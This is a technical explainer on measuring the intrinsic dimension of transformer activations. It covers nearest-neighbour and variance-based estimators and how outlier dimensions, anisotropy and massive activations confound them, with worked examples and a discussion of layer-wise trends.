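# Outlier dimensions and anisotropy as confounds in intrinsic-dimension estimates of transformer activations

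## What intrinsic dimension, anisotropy and outlier dimensions are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is an activation, or hidden state. The number of coordinates in an activation, for example 4,096, is its ambient dimension. This number is the same at every layer, which Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, consider helpful for comparing layers, since the width of an image network usually changes from layer to layer.

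To study a layer, a researcher runs many texts through the model and stores one activation per text, usually that of the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last position has access to the whole text. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, did this with 10,000 wikitext prompts and three models of roughly seven to eight billion parameters, which gave a cloud of 10,000 points for each layer of each model. The estimated dimension also depends on where in the layer the activations are collected. Joshi and colleagues took two clouds per layer from 28 models, one from the residual stream and one from the output of the layer's MLP (its feed-forward part) before that output joins the stream. Across the layers, the estimated dimension showed clear peaks for the MLP outputs and changed more gradually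 for the residual stream.

Intrinsic-dimension estimates are computed from distances or variances, which depend on how large the numbers in each coordinate are. Suppose the estimate for such a cloud is 12 for one model and 25 for another. If a few coordinates in one model have a range fifty times that of the rest, or if all its activations share a large constant part, the gap might reflect only how the coordinates are scaled, and not that the second model tracks about twice as many independent properties of the text.

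### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the data lie. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, illustrate it with surfaces in three-dimensional space, including the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. A point on the sheet has three coordinates in the surrounding space, so the ambient dimension is 3. But its distance along the spiral and its height are enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. It would still be 2 if the roll were in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

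One can also see the dimension by counting points. Double the radius of a small ball centred on the sheet, and the ball holds about four times as many points; in a solid block it would hold eight times as many. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$. The formal version is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer identify as the common target of the nearest-neighbour estimators below:

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

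Here $P(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data distribution inside a ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$.

Multiplying one coordinate by 100 makes the sheet longer, but it is still two-dimensional. More generally, Schulte and Rügamer note that the dimension stays the same under any bi-Lipschitz map, meaning one that stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed bounds. Rescaling coordinates by non-zero factors is such a map. Rescaling can still change an estimate, because an estimate never reaches the limit of zero distance in which the dimension is defined. With 10,000 points spread over a dozen or more dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is some way off, and the estimate describes the cloud at that distance.

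### TwoNN, from two distances per point

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues proposed the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour ($r_1$) and second-nearest neighbour ($r_2$).

The derivation starts from a single point and a ball that grows around it. Assume that near this point the data fill a $d$-dimensional patch evenly, with $\rho$ points per unit of volume. By the time the ball touches the first neighbour it has covered a volume $\omega_d r_1^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Before it touches the second neighbour it covers a further shell of volume $\omega_d(r_2^d-r_1^d)$. If the points are scattered at random with constant density (a Poisson process), these two volumes are independent, and both follow an exponential distribution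 with rate $\rho$. Write $\mu=r_2/r_1$ for the ratio of the distances. The ratio of the shell to the first ball is then

$$R=\frac{r_2^d-r_1^d}{r_1^d}=\mu^d-1.$$

For two independent exponential quantities with the same rate, the probability that their ratio exceeds $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, whatever the rate. Setting $t=m^d-1$ gives the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$:

$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=-\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log\mu}.$$

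The method is attractive because the density $\rho$ has dropped out. A researcher does not need to know the density of each region, only that it hardly changes between the point and its second neighbour.

Facco and colleagues turned the last equation into a line fit. They sort the ratios, take the fraction of ratios up to each value as $F$, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, and read $d$ off as the slope of a line through the origin. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a maximum-likelihood version that needs no plot:

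$$\hat d=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

It is short enough to do by hand. Take five points with these invented distances:

| Point | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $\mu=r_2/r_1$ | $\log\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.40 | 0.875 |

The logarithms add up to 2.03, and $4/2.03$ is 1.97, so these five points look as if they lie on a surface. Multiplying all the distances by ten would not change the estimate, because it depends only on their ratios. A quicker method, also given in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), sets $F$ to one half. Dividing $\log 2$ by the logarithm of the median ratio then gives an estimate of 2.06. The line fit gives 2.75 on the same numbers, after dropping point E because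 its $1-F$ is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Five points are too few for a precise estimate. The distribution that Denti and colleagues derive for $\hat d$ gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 5.0 for this example. With 10,000 ratios, if they were independent, the interval would shrink to about 2% either side of the estimate, so a gap between 12 and 25 is very unlikely to be sampling noise. However, that gap corresponds to a small difference in distances. The median ratio is $2^{1/12}$, or 1.059, in 12 dimensions and 1.028 in 25, so the second neighbour is typically 6% farther away than the first in one cloud and 3% farther in the other. Anything that shifts this ratio by a few percentage points could double or halve the estimate.

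In the original tests, Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 on 2,500 points from a two-dimensional Swiss roll, and 14.09 on a uniform 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to avoid edges. The method was much less accurate on a 20-dimensional cloud whose vector lengths follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so that some points lie extremely far out. The estimate there was 6.05, because a few very large ratios lowered the slope of the fitted line. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.16 and barely changed the other two estimates. Facco and colleagues adopted this trimming as the standard procedure. Papers should report whether they use it, since on heavy-tailed data it can affect the estimate more than any other step.

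### MLE and GRIDE, from more distant neighbours

The older method, known simply as MLE for maximum-likelihood estimator, uses all of the first $k$ neighbours. In 2004 Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived the estimate at a point $x$ from the same picture of evenly scattered points in a small ball:

$$\hat d_k(x)=\frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1)+\log(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

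$T_j$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour. With $k=2$, the formula uses a single ratio of distances, the same one TwoNN uses. A larger $k$ requires the stronger assumption that density is roughly constant out to the $k$-th neighbour, but it makes each point's estimate less noisy by using more distances.

This formula gives one estimate per point, and there are two ways to average them. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average over points, then averaged again over $k$ from 10 to 20. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that maximizing the likelihood requires averaging the inverses and inverting the result, as Denti and colleagues recount. On the five points above, with $k=2$, the ordinary average is 6.4 and the average through inverses is 2.5. The ordinary average is least reliable at $k=2$, because a single ratio close to 1 produces a huge estimate (20.5 for point A). The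 error is smaller at the values of $k$ that people use. In the ideal model, the ordinary average is about 12% too high at $k=10$ and 6% too high at $k=20$. Two estimates labeled "MLE" can therefore still differ by that much on identical activations.

GRIDE, the estimator of Denti and colleagues, goes back to one ratio per point but lets the user choose the neighbours. Take the $n_1$-th and the $n_2$-th, with $n_1<n_2$, and let $\mu$ be the larger distance divided by the smaller. Under constant density its probability density is

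$$f(\mu)=\frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1},\qquad \mu>1,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, a normalising constant here. The estimate is the value of $d$ that maximises the log-likelihood, which apart from terms without $d$ is

$$n\log d-n_1d\sum_i\log\mu_i+(n_2-n_1-1)\sum_i\log\left(1-\mu_i^{-d}\right).$$

The maximum generally has no closed formula, but the curve has a single peak that is easy to find numerically. With $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$, the estimator reduces to TwoNN. Most users set $n_2=2n_1$. The density has to be roughly constant out to the $n_2$-th neighbour.

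More distant neighbours make the assumption harder to satisfy, but *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that they should be far enough away that small random disturbances no longer matter. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral, whose true dimension is 1, and added random noise to all three coordinates. TwoNN gave 2.99, because at the shortest distances the noise spreads the points in all three dimensions. GRIDE gave 2.70 with neighbours 100 and 200, 1.56 with neighbours 250 and 500, and 1.00 with neighbours 750 and 1,500. A neighbourhood can also be too large. On evenly filled cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, the same team saw the estimates fall towards 1 as the neighbourhood grew to include most of the data.

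Because the estimate depends on the scale, the usual advice is to look for a plateau, a range of neighbours over which the estimate hardly changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows this advice and selects a scale for the models and training checkpoints it covers. Schulte and Rügamer instead averaged the estimates from six fixed scales, from the ratio of the second and first neighbour distances up to that of the 64th and 32nd. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different quantities, so it would be rash to compare their estimates directly.

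All three estimators also tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high. Levina and Bickel reported this for their estimator and attributed it mainly to sample size, because a small ball in many dimensions contains hardly any points unless the sample is enormous. Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

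Variance-based measures start somewhere else. They use the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the cloud spreads most, second most, and so on. The simplest measure counts how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the total variance, say 90%. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

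$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this is exactly $n$. If one of the $n$ shrinks a little, the result falls a little below $n$, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this measure as a soft lower bound on the rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

Effective rank has the same purpose. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it for any matrix through its singular values $\sigma_k$, which for a covariance matrix are the eigenvalues. Each is divided by their sum to give shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

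$$ER=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank ranges from 1, when one direction carries all the variance, to the rank of the matrix, when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Many small eigenvalues raise the effective rank more than they raise the participation ratio.

Effective rank depends on which matrix it is computed from. Some analysts use the covariance matrix, and others use the centred table of activations, whose singular values are proportional to the standard deviations rather than the variances. For example, a flat rectangular sheet ten times as long as it is wide is two-dimensional, but the variances along its length and width are in the ratio 100 to 1. Its participation ratio is therefore 1.02, and its effective rank is 1.06 when computed from the covariance matrix and 1.36 when computed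 from the activation table.

These measures describe how evenly the variance is spread. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality, describes the idea as finding the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. This number can be lower or higher than the dimension of the surface the data lie on. It is too low for the elongated sheet and can be far too high for a curve. Points on a circle have the same variance along both axes of the plane, so the participation ratio is 2, although one angle locates every point. If the same angle $t$ determines a hundred coordinates, $\cos t,\sin t,\cos 2t,\sin 2t$ and so on up to $\cos 50t,\sin 50t$, all hundred have equal variance and no two are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are then both 100, but the data still form a single closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

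*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) warns that measures based on principal components fail when the points lie on a strongly curved surface, and adds a local participation ratio computed on each point's neighbours. This solves the curvature problem but requires choosing a neighbourhood size.

The two kinds of measure can give very different values for the same cloud. Levina and Bickel drew points from a five-dimensional normal distribution in which every pair of coordinates has correlation $\rho$. As $\rho$ rises towards 1, the cloud stretches along one direction. Their nearest-neighbour estimate did not drop until $\rho$ was very close to 1. The participation ratio falls much sooner. At $\rho=0.9$, one eigenvalue is 4.6 and the other four are 0.1, which gives a ratio of 1.18. Neither measure is wrong, since the points vary in five directions but nearly all of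 the variance lies along one of them.

### Anisotropy, global and local

A cloud of points is isotropic if it spreads equally in all directions around its centre, and anisotropic otherwise. In work on language models, "anisotropy" often refers to a different measurement, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A high average means that the activations lie in a narrow cone with its tip at the origin.

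The average cosine between activations depends on where the origin is, unlike their spread around the centre. Suppose every activation is the sum of a constant vector and a random part that varies equally in all directions, and that the constant vector is three times as long as the random part typically is. The average cosine is then about 0.9, even though the activations form a round cloud centred far from the origin. Readers therefore can't tell from the average cosine alone whether a cloud is round or stretched along one direction.

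Global anisotropy describes the whole cloud, using the average cosine or how unequal the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are. Local anisotropy describes how unequal the variances are in different directions among a point's nearest neighbours. The two can differ. For example, two round ten-dimensional balls with variance 1 in every direction and centres 20 units apart form a very elongated cloud, with a participation ratio of about 1.2, because the line between the centres carries most of the variance. Inside either ball, however, the neighbours spread evenly over all ten dimensions. A hollow sphere has equal variance in every direction overall, but every small patch of it is flat. Nearest-neighbour estimators work on neighbourhoods, so high global anisotropy is weak evidence about how they will behave.

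### Three different things called outliers

Papers on transformers use "outlier", "rogue dimension" and "anisotropy" for at least three patterns in the activations. These patterns often occur together but affect intrinsic-dimension estimates differently.

A shared offset is a vector that all activations have in common, and it produces the cone. For example, each activation may be the same long vector plus a small difference specific to the token. The offset may be spread over many coordinates or concentrated in one. It cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, so it does not affect Euclidean distances. Subtracting the mean before computing the covariance matrix removes it there too. For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, computes participation ratio and effective rank on centred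 data. Without centring, the values were smaller because the mean direction dominated the spectrum.

A high-variance coordinate varies far more than the others across all tokens. For example, coordinate 12 swings between −100 and 100 from token to token while every other coordinate stays within 2 of zero. This coordinate contributes to the distances between activations and accounts for a large share of the total variance.

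An outlier dimension is usually defined as a coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others across many tokens. This definition causes confusion because it covers two cases, and a measure that reacts strongly to one can be unaffected by the other. Suppose there are 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the mean of one coordinate becomes 50, the average cosine rises from 0 to about 0.38, while the participation ratio of the centred data stays at 4,096. If instead its standard deviation becomes 50, the average cosine stays at 0 and the participation ratio falls to about 7.

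A massive activation is an extremely large value in a fixed coordinate on only a few tokens, usually the first. For example, coordinate 12 might be 900 on the first token of every text and near zero on all the rest. Whether this affects an estimate depends on which tokens are in the cloud. The massive activation may be absent if the researcher kept only the last tokens of long prompts. But if the cloud pools every token of 200-token texts, one token in 200 has the large value, which gives the coordinate a variance of about 4,000. In a table of variances, it looks the same as a coordinate that varies widely across many tokens, even though it is near zero on 199 tokens in 200.

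Researchers can remove such effects in several ways before estimating a dimension. Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate variance 1 but leaves the correlations between coordinates. Whitening also removes the correlations, by rotating the cloud to its principal components and rescaling each component to variance 1. Removal deletes the outlier coordinates or sets them to zero; the two have the same effect on distances. Winsorising, a gentler variant, keeps every coordinate but clips values beyond a set limit to that limit. Researchers must also choose which tokens to compute the means and standard deviations from, how extreme a coordinate must be before they remove it, and, for whitening, how to handle components with almost no variance.

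## Theory: how an outlier dimension changes an estimate

Whether any of these corrections is worth making depends on how an outlier changes the estimate, and much of that follows from the definitions alone. This section uses an invented cloud of 10,000 points as an example. Each point has 20 ordinary coordinates, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an outlier, coordinate 21. Coordinate 21 will first have a large mean, then a large standard deviation, and finally an enormous value on only a few points. All figures for this cloud are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published experiments.

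### Shifts, rotations and cosine distance

Adding a shared offset or rotating the cloud leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Multiplying all coordinates by the same number preserves the ratios of distances, a property that *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) treats as a key requirement for any estimator. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE therefore give exactly the same result after any combination of these three changes, at any sample size. So do the participation ratio and the effective rank of centred data.

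Rotating the activations doesn't change any of these measures, so a high-variance direction has the same effect on them whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread across a thousand. A model with no visible outlier coordinate can therefore still have a direction that distorts its dimension estimates.

Suppose coordinate 21 has a mean of 20 and still has a standard deviation of 1. The average squared length of a point is then 400 + 21 = 421, and the average product of two different points is 400, so the average cosine similarity is about 400/421, or 0.95. The cloud is extremely anisotropic by the usual measure, but every estimate from Euclidean distances is the same as it would be with a mean of 0.

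Cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) does change, because it depends on where the origin is. Suppose three points are zero everywhere except in two coordinates each. A has 1 in the first ordinary coordinate and 20 in coordinate 21, B has 1 in the first and 23 in coordinate 21, and C has 1 in the second and 20 in coordinate 21. C is closer to A than B is in Euclidean distance (1.4 against 3), but B is closer in cosine distance (0.00002 against 0.0025). Because of the offset, differences along its direction have almost no effect on cosine distance, so an estimator that uses cosine distances on this cloud depends almost entirely on the 20 ordinary coordinates.

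Cosine distance also causes a second, purely arithmetical error. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so every ratio $\mu$ becomes $\mu^2$. A lemma in Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, gives the consequence:

$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\mu^2>m)=m^{-d/2}.$$

The estimate is 6, half the correct value of 12. Taking the square root of the cosine distance corrects the halving, but the estimate still depends on the origin.

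Subtracting one point from another cancels any offset they share, so a shared offset does not affect cosines measured from a data point instead of the origin. *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) uses such cosines to estimate dimension, taking the angles between the lines that join a point to its neighbours. If the directions of these lines spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between them is $1/d$, so the estimate is the inverse of that average.

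### What survives stretching: the Lipschitz lemma

Most preprocessing does more than shift or rotate. Multiplying a single coordinate by a constant, standardising and whitening all stretch some directions more than others. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number $L$, it never multiplies the distance between two points by more than $L$. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension, and the effect of such preprocessing on the true dimension follows from this lemma.

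The proof is short. Because of the limit on stretching, $f$ sends everything in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ into the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$. The second ball therefore holds at least as much of the new distribution $P'$ as the first held of the old distribution $P$:

$$P'\big(B(f(x),Lr)\big)\;\ge\;P\big(B(x,r)\big).$$

We take logarithms and divide by $\log(Lr)$, which reverses the inequality because $\log(Lr)$ is negative for small $r$. Since $\log(Lr)=\log r+\log L$, the fixed term $\log L$ becomes negligible relative to $\log r$ as $r$ shrinks, and in the limit we get $d'(f(x))\le d(x)$.

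A Lipschitz function can reduce the dimension of a set, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but it cannot increase it, because it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A space-filling curve is continuous but has no such limit, and it covers a whole square with a line by stretching shorter distances by ever larger factors. Schulte and Rügamer also give the rule for Hölder functions, a wider class for which $\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\|x-y\|^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ at most 1. These functions can increase the dimension by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. The space-filling curve has $\alpha=1/2$ and increases the dimension from 1 to 2.

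A bi-Lipschitz map and its inverse are both Lipschitz, so the lemma applies in both directions and the map preserves dimension. Every invertible linear map is bi-Lipschitz, so stretching coordinate 21 a hundredfold leaves the true dimension of the example cloud at 21. Standardising also preserves the dimension, as does whitening if no component has zero variance. Removing or winsorising a coordinate is Lipschitz but not invertible, so it can lower the true dimension but cannot raise it. For example, deleting coordinate 21 lowers the dimension from 21 to 20.

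### Why this does not protect an estimate

Such changes of scale can affect TwoNN, although Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) come close to concluding otherwise in *The Geometric Wall*. They measured TwoNN in every layer of two Gemma 2 models to explain why sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, work better in some layers than in others. They discuss both the Euclidean distance between activations and a distance based on how much the model's next-token prediction changes, but they computed only the Euclidean distance. They argue that their estimate is also consistent with the dimension under the prediction-based distance, because intrinsic dimension does not depend on the metric as long as every direction of change in the activation has some effect on the prediction.

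The argument is sound for the dimension itself, since switching between two such metrics is a bi-Lipschitz change in any small region. It does not hold for an estimate from 50,000 activations, because TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours and, as Zaher and colleagues note, activations that are close by one metric may be far apart by the other. The paper's main findings do not depend on this argument, because sparse autoencoders minimise Euclidean error, which makes Euclidean distance the relevant one. But the argument gives no reason to expect TwoNN to return the same value after a rescaling. The team centred the activations and discarded the 5% with the largest norms and the 5% with the smallest. Centring does not change Euclidean neighbours, so a coordinate with high variance on ordinary tokens would remain.

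Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics*, shows how far estimates from finite samples are from the limit in a case where the true dimension is known. He simulated a small molecule whose ten heavy atoms can move relative to one another in 24 independent ways. TwoNN gave 7.6 from 100 snapshots, 13.1 from 10,000 and 15.6 from 200,000. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of points and $d$ is the dimension. In 24 dimensions the main error term shrinks as $N^{-1/12}$, so two thousand times more data roughly halves it. By fitting the predicted curve to his estimates, Capelli extrapolated to a limit between 23.5 and 25.3, so the limit is real, but no sample of practical size reaches it. In the 21-coordinate example, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour would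 take about two million times as many points.

Stretching can change the TwoNN estimate only to the extent that density varies over the distance to a point's neighbours. If the density around a point is constant out to its second neighbour, a linear map turns that evenly filled region into another evenly filled region with a different density. TwoNN does not depend on the value of a constant density, so the distribution of the ratios stays the same and stretching has no effect. In the example cloud, density varies a great deal over this distance, because a typical point's nearest neighbour is more than 3 units away, or more than three standard deviations of an ordinary coordinate.

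### A coordinate with high variance

Let coordinate 21 have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The covariance matrix has twenty eigenvalues of 1 and one of $s^2$, so the participation ratio is

$$PR=\frac{(20+s^2)^2}{20+s^4}.$$

This is 21 at $s=1$, half that at $s=2.7$, and 1.4 at $s=10$. The effective rank falls less steeply. At $s=10$, it is 2.6 when computed from the covariance matrix and 13.9 when computed from the table of activations.

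A nearest-neighbour estimate changes only at a much larger variance, because a high-variance coordinate rules out neighbours only when too few points have similar values on it. The last column of this table gives the number of points whose value on coordinate 21 is within 3 units of that of a point in the middle of the cloud.

| $s$ | Participation ratio | Average gap between successive values of coordinate 21 | Other points within 3 units along coordinate 21 |
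|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.00025 | about 9,970 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.0025 | about 2,360 |
| 100 | 1.004 | 0.025 | about 240 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.5 | about 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 25 | usually none |

At $s=100$, coordinate 21 carries 99.8% of the variance, but each point still has about 240 others with a similar value of that coordinate, and the 20 ordinary coordinates determine which of them is nearest. Stretching the coordinate spreads the points over $s$ times as much space, which for a nearest-neighbour estimator is roughly the same as keeping only $N/s$ of them. For Capelli's molecule, the estimate was 15.1 from 100,000 snapshots and 13.1 from a tenth as many. If the example cloud behaved similarly, a coordinate with ten times the usual spread would lower the TwoNN estimate by about 2, while the participation ratio would fall by 19.6.

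For TwoNN to approach 1, the closest point must be the one next in line along coordinate 21, whatever its other coordinates are. Near the middle of the cloud there are $N/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ points per unit of length along that coordinate. The nearest one on either side is then at a typical distance of

$$r\approx\frac{s\sqrt{2\pi}}{2N}\approx 1.25\,\frac{s}{N}.$$

Two randomly chosen points also differ in the ordinary coordinates. Each of the 20 contributes 2 to the squared distance on average, which makes 40, a distance of 6.3. The total distance $R$ to that point therefore satisfies $R^2\approx r^2+40$. The number of points within $R$ grows in proportion to $r=\sqrt{R^2-40}$, and the dimension that TwoNN picks up is the slope of this growth on logarithmic scales:

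$$\frac{d\log r}{d\log R}=\frac{R^2}{R^2-40}=1+\frac{40}{r^2}.$$

Capelli derives the same expression for a surface with noise around it. Here coordinate 21 corresponds to the surface and the ordinary coordinates to the noise. The estimate is about 2 when $r$ is 6.3, which means $s\approx5N$, or about 50,000 for 10,000 points. So TwoNN tends to 1 only when $s/N$ is at least comparable with the typical distance in the other coordinates. The formula holds only for large $s$, because it assumes that $r^2$ is well above the random variation in the rest of the squared distance, which is about 13 here. For smaller $s$, the ordinary coordinates determine which points are neighbours.

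The threshold drops to $s=500$ with 100 points instead of 10,000. It also drops when an estimator uses more distant neighbours. The 64th neighbour is about 64 times as far along coordinate 21 as the first, so with 10,000 points the threshold at that range is $s\approx800$. GRIDE can use more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of small noise, but this makes it more sensitive to a high-variance coordinate. A drop in the estimate at larger scales may therefore come from such a coordinate, and a researcher looking for a plateau might choose a scale where that coordinate dominates.

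A calibration test in *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) fits this account, although it was run for a different purpose. The test placed 500 points on spheres of known dimension in a 32-coordinate space and added noise with a scale of 0.05. For the one-dimensional sphere, a circle, TwoNN gave an estimate of 18.7. If the circle's radius was 1, the two coordinates that contain it had about 14 times the standard deviation of the rest, and the participation ratio would be 2.3. Successive points around the circle would be only 0.013 apart on average, less than the noise in a single coordinate, so the noise would have determined which points were neighbours. The paper later flagged all its intrinsic-dimension measurements as unreliable. Facco and colleagues had found the same dependence on scale using a flat plane with faint noise in 20 further directions. Their estimate was 2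 at around 1,000 points, fell to 1 with very few, and rose above 2 when more points brought neighbours within the range of the noise.

An outlier coordinate and a noisy coordinate differ only in scale. Shrinking twenty coordinates by a factor of 100 has exactly the same effect on these estimates as stretching the remaining one by 100. Corrections such as whitening therefore carry their own risks, because they enlarge the directions with the least variance.

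### A huge value on a few points

In the third version, coordinate 21 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 99% of the points. On the other 1% (100 points), it varies around 1,000 with the same standard deviation. Its variance over the whole cloud is about 9,900, and the participation ratio is 1.004, the same to three decimals as when the coordinate varies with $s=100$ on every point.

Each point's nearest neighbours are in its own cloud. A point without the huge value is about 1,000 units from any point that has it and a few units from its nearest ordinary neighbour. The 9,900 ordinary points therefore have exactly the neighbours they would have if the other 100 were deleted, and about 98% of them keep both of the neighbours that TwoNN uses. The 100 extreme points form a small, sparse cloud that also has 21 dimensions, and they supply only 1% of the ratios.

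The effect is larger if the huge values differ widely from one another, so that each extreme point is isolated along coordinate 21. In the worst case, the neighbourhoods of these points look one-dimensional. The average of $\log\mu$, which is $1/d$ under ideal conditions, then becomes $0.99/21+0.01$, so 1% of the points lower the TwoNN estimate from 21 to 17.5, or by about a sixth. The usual step of discarding the largest 10% of the ratios removes most of this effect, because ratios from one-dimensional neighbourhoods are nearly all among the largest. An MLE that takes the ordinary average over points would fall only to 20.8.

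Massive activations often occur at the first token, where duplicates are the more likely problem. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so two texts that begin with the same token have the same vector there. The distance between them is zero, and the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is undefined when $r_1=0$. Thordsen and Schubert note that zero distances cause problems for most estimators and that analysts commonly remove such points. A cloud that pools all token positions therefore needs a check for duplicates as well as for outliers.

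### Can the dimension rise from one layer to the next?

Studies of neural networks commonly find that the estimated dimension rises over the early layers and falls later. Many interpret this as a change in the activations themselves. For instance, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models, attributes the rise to the models integrating context and the later fall to compression towards the prediction.

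Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise cannot be a rise in true dimension. Linear maps, the common activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, so their composition is too. If the cloud after a layer is the image of the cloud before it, the lemma implies that the pointwise dimension can only stay the same or fall at each layer. Yet the estimates rise, both in the language models they measured and in image networks. A constant bias would not explain this, because it would not alter the direction of change. They conclude that the layer-wise pattern is "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension.

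Self-attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens, is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict their claim to such sets. The 2020 paper warns that the constant can be so large that knowing it exists is of little use. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for tokens within a fixed radius, the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the sequence length. The lemma holds with any finite constant, and because pointwise dimension concerns only very small balls, the function only needs to be Lipschitz near each point. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), confirms that standard self-attention has this local property.

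A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes the activations after a layer are a function of the activations before it. This is false for last-token activations because, as Schulte and Rügamer say, the new last-token vector depends on the previous vectors at all positions. For example, if every prompt ends with a full stop and the model adds no position information to its input vectors, the last-token cloud before the first layer is a single point. After the layer, the cloud contains as many different points as there are different contexts, which would be impossible if each new last-token vector were a function of the old one alone.

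The same can happen with continuous quantities. Suppose each prompt has two tokens, and each token's starting vector varies along one coordinate, by $a$ for the first token and $b$ for the last. Before the layer, the last-token cloud is a line, because only $b$ varies. Attention then copies $a$ into an unused coordinate of the last token's vector, and the cloud becomes a sheet. Each step is Lipschitz, yet the cloud's dimension rises from 1 to 2.

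The theorem does cover the whole sequence of vectors, because a layer computes the new sequence only from the old one. In the two-token case, the sequence's dimension is 2 throughout. Picking out the last vector is also a Lipschitz map, so the last-token dimension can never exceed that of the whole input. For prompts of dozens of tokens, this bound is too high to rule out much. In particular, it allows the last-token dimension to rise over the early layers, where one would expect information from other positions to arrive.

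The contradiction therefore holds for image networks when researchers record the complete output of each layer, as Schulte and Rügamer did for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, they recorded only one summary token per image, which leaves the same gap as for language models. In both vision transformers and language models, a rising estimate may reflect a real increase, a change in how unequal the variances are, or some of each, and the theorem cannot be used to tell which.

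### Text inputs have dimension zero

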